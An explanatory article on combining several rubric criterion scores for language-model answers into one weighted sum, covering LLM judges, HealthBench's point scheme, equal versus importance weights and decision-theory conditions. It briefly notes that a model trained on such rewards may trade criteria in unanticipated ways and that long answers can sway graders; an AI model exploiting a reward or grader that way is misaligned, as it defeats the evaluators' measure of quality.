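# Combining several quality criteria into one score for language-model outputs: the weighted sum and its limits

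## How several criterion scores become one number

A weighted sum turns several scores for the same thing into one number by multiplying each score by a fixed weight and adding the results. Teachers have long marked essays and exams this way, and it is now the usual way to grade open-ended answers from language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A program can check the answer to an arithmetic problem because only one answer is right, but there is no single right reply to a patient who is afraid of insulin. A reply may be accurate but incomplete, or thorough but hard to follow, so evaluators score these qualities separately and then combine the scores. *ExecRubrics* (2026), a paper on automated grading, surveys several well-known grading schemes and finds that they still rely largely on a weighted sum.

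### Criteria, rubrics and judges

A criterion is one aspect of quality on which an answer gets a score, such as accuracy or clarity. It can be as narrow as a single fact the answer should contain. A rubric is the list of criteria for a task, often with a weight for each. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) divides a criterion into a name, a description and a scale, such as 1 to 5 or high, medium and low.

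The judge is the person or language model that scores the answer on the criteria. Human judges were computing weighted sums long before chatbots, sometimes without writing the weights down. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a paper on a free software package for rubric grading, uses 1,240 student answers to four college chemistry questions, which human graders had marked against 27 yes/no criteria. The data didn't include weights, so Rao and Callison-Burch fitted weights to reproduce the graders' total marks as closely as possible. For three of the four questions, the fitted weights were close to whole numbers and accounted for at least 98.5% of the variation in the marks.

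Model judges are the default for grading at scale, and their errors are uneven. When Siro and colleagues had models apply human rubrics, the models' scores correlated with human scores at roughly 0.8 to 0.9 on two sets of chatbot replies, about 0.5 on one set of summaries, and below 0.3 on summaries of biomedical papers. The models judged fluency and engagement adequately but factual criteria poorly. An error on one criterion changes the total by the size of the error times that criterion's weight. If the score for accuracy is off by 0.2, the total is off by 0.12 when accuracy has a weight of 0.6, but by only 0.04 when the weight is 0.2.

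Criterion scores come in several kinds. A yes/no score is 1 if the answer satisfies the criterion and 0 if it does not. A graded score has levels, which the evaluator maps onto the range from 0 to 1, so that 4 on a scale of 1 to 5 might become 0.75. A model judge can also provide a continuous score. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, describe a common method in which the evaluator asks the judge whether the answer satisfies the criterion, then subtracts the log probability of "No" from the log probability of "Yes". A positive result means the judge gave "Yes" the higher probability. Counting positive results as 1 and all others as 0 turns this into a yes/no score.

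Yes/no scores discard the difference between a near miss and a complete failure, and Fan and colleagues note that they leave many answers tied. Graded scores require the judge to make finer distinctions. Rao and Callison-Burch tested a model judge on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. It matched the reference label 87% of the time for factual accuracy, the only yes/no criterion, and 38% to 58% of the time for four graded criteria. On those four, it was within one level of the reference 85% to 93% of the time. Because only one criterion was yes/no, this is weak evidence about the difference between the two formats.

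### The formula

Write s₁, s₂ and so on for an answer's scores on the criteria, each between 0 and 1, and w₁, w₂ and so on for the weights. In the form that Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, use, no weight is negative and the weights sum to 1. The total is then

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

and it too lies between 0 and 1. Any rule that turns several scores into one number is a scalarisation; the weighted sum is also known as linear scalarisation. If every criterion has the same weight, 1/n, then S is the plain average, which Yang and colleagues describe as common practice. Fan and colleagues separate two decisions that are easy to run together: how much each criterion should weigh, which experts, data or a language model may settle, and by what rule to combine the scores at all.

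Of two answers to the same question, P is correct but short on detail and a little clumsy, while Q is detailed and readable but wrong in important places.

| Answer | Accuracy | Completeness | Clarity | Total, equal weights | Total, weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.76 |
| Q | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.61 |

Q wins if the criteria are weighted equally, but with the same scores, P wins by a wider margin if accuracy gets a weight of 0.6 and the other criteria get 0.2 each.

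Simple algebra gives the accuracy weight at which P and Q switch order. Let a be the weight on accuracy, with the rest split evenly between completeness and clarity. P averages 0.55 on those two criteria and Q averages 0.925, so P's total is 0.9a + 0.55(1 − a) and Q's is 0.4a + 0.925(1 − a). The totals are equal when 0.5a = 0.375(1 − a), which gives a = 3/7, or about 0.43, and a total of 0.7 for both answers. An evaluator who sets accuracy at 0.40 therefore prefers Q and one who sets it at 0.45 prefers P, though few people could say confidently which weight matches their values.

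An answer is Pareto-optimal when no available alternative is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. If P and Q are the only candidates, both are Pareto-optimal, since P scores higher on accuracy and Q scores higher on the other two criteria.

In such a choice, the weights determine how much gain on one criterion offsets a loss on another. If an answer's accuracy changes by d₁ and its completeness by d₂, while clarity stays the same, the total changes by w₁d₁ + w₂d₂. It stays the same exactly when d₂ = −(w₁/w₂)d₁. With weights of 0.6 for accuracy and 0.2 for completeness, the ratio is 3, so a gain of 0.3 in completeness fully offsets a loss of 0.1 in accuracy. Making up for a low score on one criterion with high scores on others is called compensation.

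The scores s₁ and s₂ do not appear in that condition, so the exchange rate between the criteria is constant. A fall in accuracy from 1.0 to 0.9 takes the same gain on the other criterion to offset as a fall from 0.2 to 0.1, whether the answer is sketchy or exhaustive. Many people would want the rate to vary, since they might think that clarity is worth little in an answer that is mostly false, or that the first error in a drug dose does more damage than the fifth. No choice of weights can express either view. An evaluator could express the second by making the first error lower the accuracy score more than later ones do, but the first view concerns two criteria at once and needs a different rule for combining them.

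Yang and colleagues treat the ratio of two weights as the relative importance of the two criteria, so a criterion twice as important gets twice the weight. In the formula, the ratio of one criterion's weight to another's is the number of points on the second that make up for losing one point on the first. This number depends on the scales used for scoring. If an evaluator starts scoring completeness from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1 and keeps the same weights, the same difference in completeness counts ten times as much, even though the evaluator considers it no more important than before.

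### Checklists, penalties and clipping

Many rubrics are checklists of yes/no items, each worth a number of points, and the points need not sum to 1. The evaluator then divides by the total available:

S = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

This division is called normalisation. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Rubrics as Rewards* that it makes totals comparable between questions whose rubrics differ in length or weights. Their rubrics have 7 to 20 items, with weights of 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones and 0.3 for optional ones. With these weights, a short rubric of two essential items, one important item and one optional item would have a total weight of 3.0. An answer that missed only the optional item would score 0.9, and one that missed only an essential item would score 0.67.

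Normalising does not change which of two answers to the same question scores higher, because it divides both totals by the same number. It matters when evaluators average over questions. *LifeSearch* (2026), a test of AI research agents on everyday tasks, normalises within each task and then weights all tasks equally in the final score. An item's effect on the final score therefore depends on how many points are available in its task. Five points are a quarter of the score for a task with 20 points available, but a twentieth for a task with 100.

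Rubrics also list faults as penalty items, which have negative weights. A "yes" from the judge on a penalty item means that the answer has the fault and loses the points. Evaluators usually leave penalties out of the denominator, so a score of 1 means that an answer earned every available point and committed no listed fault. A bad enough answer can then score below zero. Rao and Callison-Burch clip each answer's score to the range from 0 to 1, raising anything below 0 to 0 and lowering anything above 1 to 1. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026), whose rubrics contain 3,934 criteria, 415 of them with negative weights, keeps negative scores as they are. Two answers that score −0.2 and 0.6 average 0.2 if the negative score is kept and 0.3 if it is first raised to 0. Clipping also gives a poor answer at −0.1 and a dangerous one at −0.9 the same score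 of 0.

A rubric made up only of penalties has no positive points to divide by, so the Autorubric software starts every answer at 1 and subtracts the fraction of the total penalty weight that the answer incurred.

Gunjal and colleagues avoid negative weights by wording each pitfall positively, for example "The response avoids misinformation", with a weight of 0.9. This ranks answers to a single question in the same order as a penalty of 0.9 would, because avoiding the pitfall makes a difference of 0.9 points under either wording. However, the scores themselves change. If a rubric has one essential item and one pitfall, a blank answer earns 0.9 of 1.9 points, or 0.47, under the positive wording because it contains no misinformation, but it earns 0 with a penalty.

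### HealthBench

In May 2025, OpenAI released HealthBench, a test of how well models handle conversations about health. It has 5,000 conversations, and in each the model must write the best possible reply to the user's last message (HTN, *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems*, 2025). Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 262 physicians and 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 criteria per conversation.

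The physicians gave each item between −10 and 10 points. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reproduces part of the rubric for a conversation in which an emergency physician asks about updated guidelines for treating cardiac arrest in hospital. An answer earns 10 points for stating correctly that the recommended depth of chest compressions has not changed, and 8 for noting that the drug vasopressin is no longer recommended as a substitute for epinephrine. It loses 6 for claiming that vasopressin should replace epinephrine, and 4 for failing to mention a standard method of confirming that a breathing tube is in place. An answer that gets the vasopressin point backwards therefore scores 14 points lower than one that gets it right, while an answer that never mentions the drug scores 8 points lower.

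A model judge, GPT-4.1 in OpenAI's own set-up, marks each item "yes" or "no". *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes how these marks become a score. Each conversation's score is the total points of the items marked "yes", including penalties, divided by the sum of all positive points. The overall score is the unweighted average of the conversation scores, and only this average is clipped to the range from 0 to 1.

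Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a guide to running the test with software from the UK AI Security Institute, illustrates the arithmetic with a patient who is nervous about starting insulin. The example has four positive items:

- explaining why insulin is needed (5 points)
- giving instructions for safety monitoring (7)
- addressing the fear of needles (6)
- advising the patient to consult a professional about doses (4)

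An answer loses 8 points for inventing clinical information and 2 for an overly complex explanation. An answer that does all four things and commits neither fault scores 22/22, or 1. One that does all four but invents clinical information scores 14/22, or 0.64. An answer that covers only monitoring and needles, without inventing anything, scores lower, at 13/22, or 0.59. Zheng and colleagues therefore class HealthBench's scoring as compensatory, with no minimum an answer must reach.

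Physicians set the points for each item, but a quality's influence on the final score also depends on how many items they wrote about it. According to Inspect Evals, 39% of the items concern completeness, 33% accuracy, 16% context awareness, 8% communication quality and 4% instruction following. These are shares of items, not points, so they show the balance only roughly. Still, a quality with few items can have only a limited effect on the score, however many points each item carries.

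OpenAI checked its judge, GPT-4.1, against doctors, and The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that it agreed with them about as often as they agreed with one another. Using a different judge can change the scores. With the cheaper GPT-4o-mini as judge on all 5,000 conversations, Inspect Evals reproduced OpenAI's score of 0.32 for GPT-4o, but got 0.22 for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared with OpenAI's published 0.16. A newer version of the test, HealthBench Professional, covers 525 cases built on clinicians' own queries. Its official score includes an adjustment for length because long answers can sway automated graders, according to *InclusionMed* (2026).

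### What the total is for

The simplest use of a total is to report quality, which makes the level of the number matter. That level is less informative than it seems, because it describes an answer relative to one rubric and one judge. According to Inspect Evals, physicians who wrote HealthBench answers without AI help scored 0.13. Their score probably reflects how many points the rubrics reserve for thoroughness as well as how good their advice was.

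Scores used to rank models can be less exact, since only their order has to be right. Rao and Callison-Burch ranked three AI research systems on 65 expert questions with 931 criteria, weighted from 1 to 3. Two model judges ranked Google's system first, OpenAI's second and xAI's third, although Google's average score was 0.69 with the first judge and 0.81 with the second. The gap between the top two systems was statistically significant only with the first judge.

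A total can also be used to pick one answer out of many. In an experiment in *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, a strong model wrote 32 answers to each question, and the researchers scored them all on the full rubric and kept the best and the worst. Developers do something similar when they select good examples for training data. Because all the answers being compared are scored on the same rubric, normalisation doesn't affect the choice, which depends only on the weights and the scores.

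Finally, the total can serve as a reward, the number that reinforcement learning trains a model to increase. Gunjal and colleagues had a model write 16 answers to each question, used a judge to score them, and adjusted the model so that answers with higher rewards became more likely. The formula's exchange rates between criteria then influence what the model writes, and during training the model may learn to trade one criterion for another in ways the evaluator didn't anticipate.

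Evaluators disagree about how far to trust this sum. Some would weight all criteria equally, while others would weight them by importance. Some would replace the sum with a different rule, such as a gate, which is a condition that an answer must meet before its other criteria count. Others would ask the judge for a single overall verdict, or publish the separate scores with no total.

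## The case for equal weights

The simplest way to combine the criteria is to give them equal weight and report the average. The argument for this is that evaluators seldom know the right weights well enough to improve on equal ones, and that the total would often barely change if they did. Someone can accept this argument without believing that accuracy and clarity matter equally. It comes from psychometrics, the measurement of abilities and other mental traits, where researchers were already combining item scores into test scores a century ago.

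### From mental tests to linear models

Psychologists lost enthusiasm for weighting early. In *The Early Roots of Statistical Learning in the Psychometric Literature*, De Rooij, Pratiwi and colleagues (2019) quote Frank Freeman as saying in 1926 that weighting had become far less common than it was some years before, and Joy Guilford as writing in 1936 that "weighting is not worth the trouble". Edward Cureton gave a statistical reason in 1951. Least-squares regression, the usual way to fit weights, finds those that best predict an outcome, such as success in a job, in one sample of people. Those weights fit chance patterns in the sample as well as real ones. Cureton therefore expected equal weights to do better in a second sample, provided that the tester first standardised the scores (rescaled them to the same mean and spread). In 1959 Lawshe and Schucker compared least-squares weights with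 three simpler schemes, one of which just added the raw scores, and found no evidence that any of the four was better.

Theoretical support for this rule of thumb came in the 1970s. Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, credits Einhorn and Hogarth (1975) with showing that equal weights often predict better than fitted ones in new samples and almost never do drastically worse. Wainer went further and argued that equal weights lose little accuracy even when the true weights are known. The proof starts with one standardised predictor whose best weight is β. Using a different weight, a, loses (β − a)² of the outcome's variance. If the best weight is 0.9, any weight between 0.8 and 1.0 loses at most 1% of the variance.

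For k uncorrelated predictors, these losses add up. Wainer assumed that the true weights were uniformly distributed between 0.25 and 0.75, replaced each with 0.5, and put the expected loss below k/96 of the variance. The correct value is twice that, k/48, because his integral omits the density of the uniform distribution. For three predictors, the loss is about 6% of the variance, which is still modest compared with the roughly 81% that the true weights would explain on average. But the assumed range excludes predictors that hardly matter and predictors that dominate, and equal weights would be furthest off for those.

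Wainer's method was to orient every predictor so that higher values predicted a better outcome, drop the doubtful ones, standardise the rest and add them up. The psychologist Bert Green told Wainer that test makers had been discarding poor items and summing the rest in much the same way since the Army Alpha, an American intelligence test from the First World War. A checklist rubric with one point per item uses the same method.

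The best-known data come from Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), which brought together five comparisons of prediction methods. In the first, 29 clinical psychologists tried to tell psychosis from neurosis in 861 patients, using 11 scores from a personality test. In the next two, separate groups of judges predicted the first-year grades of the same 90 graduate students in Illinois from 10 measures. In the fourth, the task was to predict how faculty in Oregon would later rate 111 graduate students, using an entrance exam, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of each student's college. The last used drawn ellipses whose values the experimenters had set by a formula. Each number in the table is a correlation between the predictions and the true outcomes.

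| Task | Judges | Weights imitating the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
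| Ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – | 0.97 |

The results for random weights are averages over 10,000 draws per task, with only the direction of each predictor fixed in advance. Random weights did about as well as weights that imitated the judges, and equal weights did better than both in every row. Equal weights also beat fitted weights in three of the four rows where Dawes could compare them, but two of those rows share the same students, so equal weights won on two data sets and lost on one. The comparison with judges in the fourth row is weak because the admissions committee's ratings were usable for only 23 students. In the ellipse task, the experimenters' formula multiplied the attributes in pairs, yet a plain sum still reproduced the values almost perfectly.

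Dawes's explanation is that people are good at choosing what to measure but poor at combining the measurements. In an earlier paper, Dawes and Corrigan wrote that the skill required is to "know what variables to look at and then know how to add".

### Bias and estimation error

Fitted weights outperformed equal weights in only one data set, which had 78 patients per predictor. The Illinois data had nine students per predictor. Dawes says fitted weights start to do better at 15 to 20 observations per predictor. For the faculty ratings, researchers fitted the weights on half of the students, or about 18 per predictor, and equal weights still did better.

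Statisticians explain this by splitting a weight's expected squared error into squared bias and variance. Bias is the gap between the true weight and the average value the method gives, and variance is how much that value changes from one sample to the next. Least-squares weights are unbiased, so all their expected squared error comes from variance. Equal weights have no variance because they aren't estimated from data, but they are biased whenever the criteria differ in importance.

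Suppose that three uncorrelated criteria have true weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Equal weights are off by 0.27, 0.13 and 0.13, and their squared errors sum to 0.107. Fitted weights do better only if their standard errors are below about 0.19. If the true weights are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, equal weights are much closer, so the standard errors must be below 0.05. When these are regression weights for a standardised outcome, it takes roughly 20 observations to reach the first threshold and 300 to reach the second. Small differences in importance therefore take more data to learn, even though they matter least.

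More data reduce estimation error but not the bias of equal weights, so the argument for equal weights weakens as the sample grows. Einhorn and Hogarth accepted this and would have abandoned equal weights once a large sample showed that the true weights differ. Wainer disagreed, arguing that the loss from equal weights is small even when the true weights are known. According to de Rooij and colleagues, Pruzek and Frederick replied in 1978 that equal weights help only in very limited situations, whereas Wainer had recommended them for almost any situation.

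Richard Darlington's work of the same year points to a way between the two. An evaluator can fit a weight and then shrink it, accepting some bias in return for less variance. For one predictor, the best multiplier for the fitted weight is

s = 1 / (1 + (1 − ρ²) / (ρ²(n − 3)))

where ρ is the true correlation between predictor and outcome and n is the number of observations. With ρ = 0.3, the multiplier is 0.82 for 50 observations and 0.98 for 500. Darlington's formula pulls a weight towards zero, as most modern methods do, but the early psychometricians had in effect pulled weights towards their common average. When de Rooij and colleagues tried this with data from a questionnaire on how people regulate their emotions, it reduced prediction error. On this view, equal weights are a sensible starting point from which evaluators should depart only as far as their data justify.

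Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, state that equal weights can outperform estimated ones when data are limited and the error in estimating the weights exceeds the true differences in importance. They add that the older literature does not establish that such simple rules do better when conditions change. An evaluator who moves a rubric from medical questions to legal ones, or replaces the judge, therefore can't assume from these results that equal weights will do better.

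Weights that experts set by hand also have variance, even though they involve no regression. If one expert would give accuracy a weight of 0.4 and another would give it 0.7, the weights depend on which expert is chosen. Averaging the weights of many experts would reduce this variance, but it takes extra work that equal weights avoid.

### How much the total changes

The second half of the argument is that different weights often produce nearly the same total, and a short derivation shows when. Take K standardised criteria, and assume that every pair has the same correlation, r. Let E be the equal-weight total and W a total with weights w₁ to wₙ, where n = K and the weights sum to 1. Each criterion has a covariance of (1 + (K − 1)r)/K with E, because it correlates at 1 with itself and at r with the K − 1 others. W is a weighted average of the criteria, so its covariance with E is the same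 number, and so is the variance of E. The variance of W is the sum of the squared weights plus r times everything else, which comes to r + (1 − r)Σwᵢ². Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

corr(E, W) = √( [(1 + (K − 1)r)/K] / [r + (1 − r)Σwᵢ²] )

The squares of the weights 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 sum to 0.44. The table shows the result for three values of r. Its last column gives the share of randomly chosen pairs of answers that E and W would put in opposite orders if the totals were normally distributed.

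| Correlation between criteria | Correlation between the totals | Pairs in opposite orders |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.98 | 6% |
| 0 | 0.87 | 16% |
| −0.3 | 0.70 | 25% |

When the criteria agree strongly, tripling the weight of accuracy relative to the others changes the order of one pair of answers in sixteen, because an answer that is good on one criterion is usually good on the rest. Even scoring on accuracy alone gives a total that correlates at 0.89 with the plain average when r, the correlation between criteria, is 0.7. Decision researchers call this a flat maximum, meaning that moving a little away from the best weights makes the total only slightly worse.

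The choice of weights matters less as a rubric gets longer. With two criteria that correlate at 0.3 and are weighted 3 to 1, the weighted total correlates at 0.94 with the equal-weight total. With 20 such criteria, half weighted three times as heavily as the rest, the correlation is 0.99. Samuel Wilks proved a general result of this kind in 1938 for large numbers of positively correlated test scores. An evaluator with a 20-item checklist whose items tend to go together can therefore spend a long time debating weights that will change very few rankings.

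The case for equal weights depends on standardised scores. Dawes calls equal weighting of unstandardised, incomparable variables nonsensical, and rubric scores are rarely standardised. Equal weights on raw scores can give the criteria unequal influence, because a criterion on which answers differ widely affects the total more than one on which they score about the same.

### When criteria conflict

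The correlation between the totals falls quickly once r is negative. The pairwise correlations among three criteria can't all be below −0.5. When all three correlations equal −0.5, the equal-weight total is the same for every answer, because losses on the other criteria exactly offset any gain on one. The plain average then can't rank the answers, though any unequal weights still produce a ranking.

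McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, argued that conflict between criteria is normal when choosing among options. An admissions committee can prefer an applicant with high grades and a high test score to one with low grades and a low score without a formula, but it needs one to compare applicants who are strong on one measure and weak on the other. Anyone choosing the best option need only consider the Pareto-optimal ones, which trade one good for another. With two criteria, sorting these options from best to worst on one sorts them from worst to best on the other, even when the criteria correlate positively across the full set of options.

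McClelland calculated how well equal weights perform when the Pareto front of two criteria is a quarter-circle, which gives the criteria a correlation of about −0.93. Equal weights then account for only 12.4% of the variance in the values that a person with true weights of 0.75 and 0.25 would assign. They do better at choosing a single option. They pick the balanced one, which scores 0.71 on both criteria, and this person would value it at 90% of the best one available.

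The loss grows as the front straightens, because a small change in weights then moves the choice a long way. On a nearly straight front, equal weights lose 11% of the attainable value for someone whose true weights are only 0.6 and 0.4, and up to 47% for someone with more unequal weights. McClelland also cites a comparison of 24 cars on 11 attributes, using weights specified by the Automobile Club of Southern California. Under the club's weights, the car that equal weights selected scored 59 points and the best car scored 68, a loss of 13%.

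Both supporters and critics of equal weights cite a dispute over police ammunition in Denver. In 1974 the city's police wanted to replace their standard bullet with a hollow-point one that was more likely to stop an attacker, but opponents objected that it caused worse injuries. The researchers Hammond and Adelman had ballistics experts rate the available bullets for stopping effectiveness, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders. The policymakers could not agree on how to weight these criteria, so Hammond and Adelman proposed equal weights. They found a bullet that was better than the standard one at stopping people and less likely to injure them seriously, and the city council accepted it. Dawes presents the case as a success for simple addition.

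Equal weights were only partly responsible for the improvement, since any positive weights would have ranked the new bullet above the old one. Choosing among the new bullets was harder. McClelland re-examined the ratings of 80 bullets on stopping effectiveness and injury, and found that only three could ever come first in a weighted sum. Any weight on stopping effectiveness from 0.33 to 0.54, including the equal weight of 0.5, selects the compromise among those three. A weight of 0.55 instead selects the bullet with the highest score for stopping effectiveness and the lowest for avoiding injury. For someone whose true weight on stopping effectiveness was 0.7, the compromise bullet offered 65% of the value of the best one.

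For language models, this suggests that equal weights are safest when the answers vary widely in overall quality. If a strong model writes better than a weak one in most respects, scores on the criteria are correlated, and almost any weights will rank the strong model first. Equal weights are riskier for choosing among several good answers to one question, because those answers may differ mainly in whether they are thorough or brief, cautious or direct. An evaluator can check which situation applies by computing the correlations between criteria over the answers being compared.

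### Practical reasons for the default

Evaluators often have no data to fit weights with. Dawes's rule of 15 to 20 observations per predictor calls for 165 to 220 answers to the same question when a rubric has 11 criteria, the median in HealthBench. Each answer also needs an overall mark that doesn't come from the rubric. HealthBench has a separate rubric for each of its 5,000 conversations, so fitting weights this way would take close to a million marks.

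Equal weights can be used even when there is no measurable outcome to predict. Dawes gives the example of admitting students who will one day achieve "professional self-actualization", which nobody can define precisely or measure until decades later. The quality of a chatbot's answer is often similarly hard to define or measure, but evaluators can list what contributes to it and in which direction, which is all that equal weights require. Without a measured outcome, however, no data can show that the weights are wrong, so an evaluator with firm views about the importance of each criterion gains no statistical advantage by using equal weights instead.

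Equal weights also help when people disagree about which criteria matter most, as in Denver. If doctors, patients and lawyers rank the criteria differently, equal weights don't openly favour any of them. They are transparent too, because readers can recompute a plain average from the separate scores. A developer who evaluates its own model can't adjust the weights until that model wins, but it can still change the list of criteria. Splitting accuracy into two criteria doubles its weight relative to each of the others, so an equal-weight rubric contains judgements of importance even when nobody has written them down.

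There is little direct evidence on language models, and in some experiments unequal weights do better. An experiment by Gunjal and colleagues gives equal weights less support than its scores first suggest. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with rubrics written by another model and tested it on 1,000 HealthBench conversations. In the first version of their paper, the model scored 37.6% when they left out the importance labels and 37.2% with the full rubric. The difference is smaller than the spread they report for the score without labels (±0.5 points), so the result is effectively a tie.

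The experiment used implicit aggregation, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one overall score from 1 to 10, so it didn't compare two sums. Without the labels, the judge could still treat an error about a drug as more serious than a lapse of style. The result therefore shows that telling this judge which items mattered most made no measurable improvement, but not whether an equal-weight sum would have trained the model as well as a weighted one. Changing the criteria had larger effects. The model's score fell to 35.6% when the rubrics contained only their essential items, and to 29.0% when a fixed set of generic criteria replaced the rubrics written for each question.

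## The case for weights set by importance

A plain average can rank a wrong answer above a correct one. In an example from Yang and colleagues, one answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France, while another names the wrong city but has a heading and a friendly closing. If correctness, the heading and the closing are worth one point each, the wrong answer gets two points and the correct answer gets one. Minor qualities are usually worth something, so instead of deleting them, an evaluator can use unequal weights to make them count for less.

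### When a sum can match someone's preferences

Someone who grades meeting summaries for accuracy, completeness and clarity might always accept a drop in clarity from 0.9 to 0.7 in return for a rise in completeness from 0.5 to 0.8, however accurate the summary is. If the grader's choice between two equally accurate summaries never depends on how accurate they are, decision theorists call completeness and clarity preferentially independent of accuracy. If every group of criteria is preferentially independent of the rest, the criteria are mutually preferentially independent.

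Another grader might accept the trade in an accurate summary but refuse it in an inaccurate one, because clear writing makes errors easier to spot. That breaks the condition, even though this grader always wants more of each quality. Confidence of tone is a clearer violation. Many people want a correct answer to sound confident and a wrong one to sound hesitant, since a confident mistake is more likely to mislead. A weighted sum adds the same amount for a confident tone in both cases, so no weight can make that tone raise one answer's score and lower the other's.

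The economist Gérard Debreu proved the central result in 1960, and Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa made it a standard part of decision analysis with their 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. Suppose that there are at least three criteria, that each of them matters, and that the evaluator can rank all possible answers without going in circles or reversing a clear preference because of a tiny change in a score. A sum can then represent the evaluator's preferences exactly when the criteria are mutually preferentially independent. The sum has the form

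V = w₁v₁(s₁) + w₂v₂(s₂) + … + wₙvₙ(sₙ)

where each v converts a score into a value, from 0 for the worst level to 1 for the best. With only two criteria, independence isn't enough, and the trade-offs must satisfy a further condition. An evaluator can test for independence by checking each pair of criteria against the rest, which means 55 pairs for a rubric with 11 criteria.

Because this conversion can be curved, Debreu's sum can subtract more for the first error than for the fifth, which a weighted sum of raw scores can't do. The theorem doesn't cover checklists, however, because it requires scores that vary continuously and a yes/no item has only two levels. In a 1959 paper on probability whose mathematics carries over to checklists, Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg showed that preferences over combinations of five items can satisfy independence without matching any set of weights.

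### What a weight measures

In Debreu's sum, a criterion's weight is the value of moving from its worst level to its best while everything else stays the same. The weight therefore has no meaning until someone defines those two levels.

Suppose an evaluator scores accuracy and completeness from 0 to 1 and weights them at 0.6 and 0.2. The answers to one question range from 0.85 to 0.95 in accuracy and from 0.2 to 0.9 in completeness, so going from the lowest to the highest score adds 0.06 to the total for accuracy and 0.14 for completeness. If the evaluator rescales each criterion so that the lowest score among these answers becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, the ratio of the accuracy weight to the completeness weight must change from 3:1 to 3:7 to express the same preferences. An evaluator who kept the 3:1 ratio because accuracy is "three times as important" would make accuracy count seven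 times as much relative to completeness as before.

Swing weighting avoids this by asking the evaluator to compare changes across each criterion's range. Detlof von Winterfeldt and Ward Edwards described the method in 1986. The evaluator imagines an answer at the worst level on every criterion and chooses which criterion to raise to its best level first. That swing gets 100 points, and the evaluator rates the other swings relative to it. Going from several serious errors to none might get 100 points, going from half of the key points to all of them 40, and going from hard to follow to easy to follow 20. Dividing by the total of 160 gives weights of 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125. The evaluator can check these weights by asking whether fixing 40% of the accuracy problem would be as good as fixing all of the completeness problem.

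A yes/no item has only one possible swing, from failing it to satisfying it. The HealthBench physicians who gave each item up to 10 points were therefore answering something close to a swing question. To weight a graded criterion such as "clarity, from 1 to 5", an expert has to guess how bad an answer that scores 1 would be.

### Experts, labels and direct requests

Weights set by experts reflect knowledge that a general-purpose model may lack, but Yang and colleagues describe them as costly and hard to scale. Physicians weighted the criteria for each question in HealthBench, but a developer who trains a model on thousands of new questions can't have them do this for each one.

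Sorting criteria into a few levels, as Gunjal and colleagues did, is easier than choosing numbers. Even if the labels are reliable, turning them into numbers is a separate judgement with large effects. In their scheme, an essential item has a weight of 1.0 and an optional one 0.3, so four optional items outweigh one essential item. If optional items had a weight of 0.2, it would take six.

Showing a language model the whole rubric and asking for all the weights at once takes the least compute. But the model must compare every criterion with every other in a single reply, and Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which models gave inconsistent numerical ratings and one rating influenced the next. Some developers make the weights more stable by asking several times and averaging them.

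### Down-weighting criteria that overlap

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, derive weights without asking anyone what matters. They treat each criterion as a vote on which of two answers is better. The average vote leans towards the better answer by an amount μ, and errors in the votes have a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each vote varies and which votes tend to go wrong together. Under their assumptions, the chance that the weighted vote picks the worse answer is at most

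exp(−½ (w·μ)² / (wᵀΣw))

The numerator grows with the useful signal in the total, and the denominator grows with the total's error. Criteria with the same errors increase that error faster than criteria with different ones, so by this bound it is better to spread weight over criteria that provide separate information.

Finding the best weights would require knowing μ, which takes labelled examples of better and worse answers. Shen and colleagues avoid this by "whitening" the scores, or transforming them so that they are uncorrelated and equally spread out, and then adding them with equal weights. They can estimate the covariances from unlabelled answers. This is equivalent to weighting the original scores by Σ^(−1/2) applied to a list of ones. For three equally variable criteria, two of which correlate at 0.8 while the third is uncorrelated with both, the weights are about 0.30, 0.30 and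 0.40 when scaled to sum to 1.

The method counts a repeated point less than twice, but it doesn't account for how important each criterion is. A trivial criterion unrelated to the others gets more weight than either of two essential criteria that overlap.

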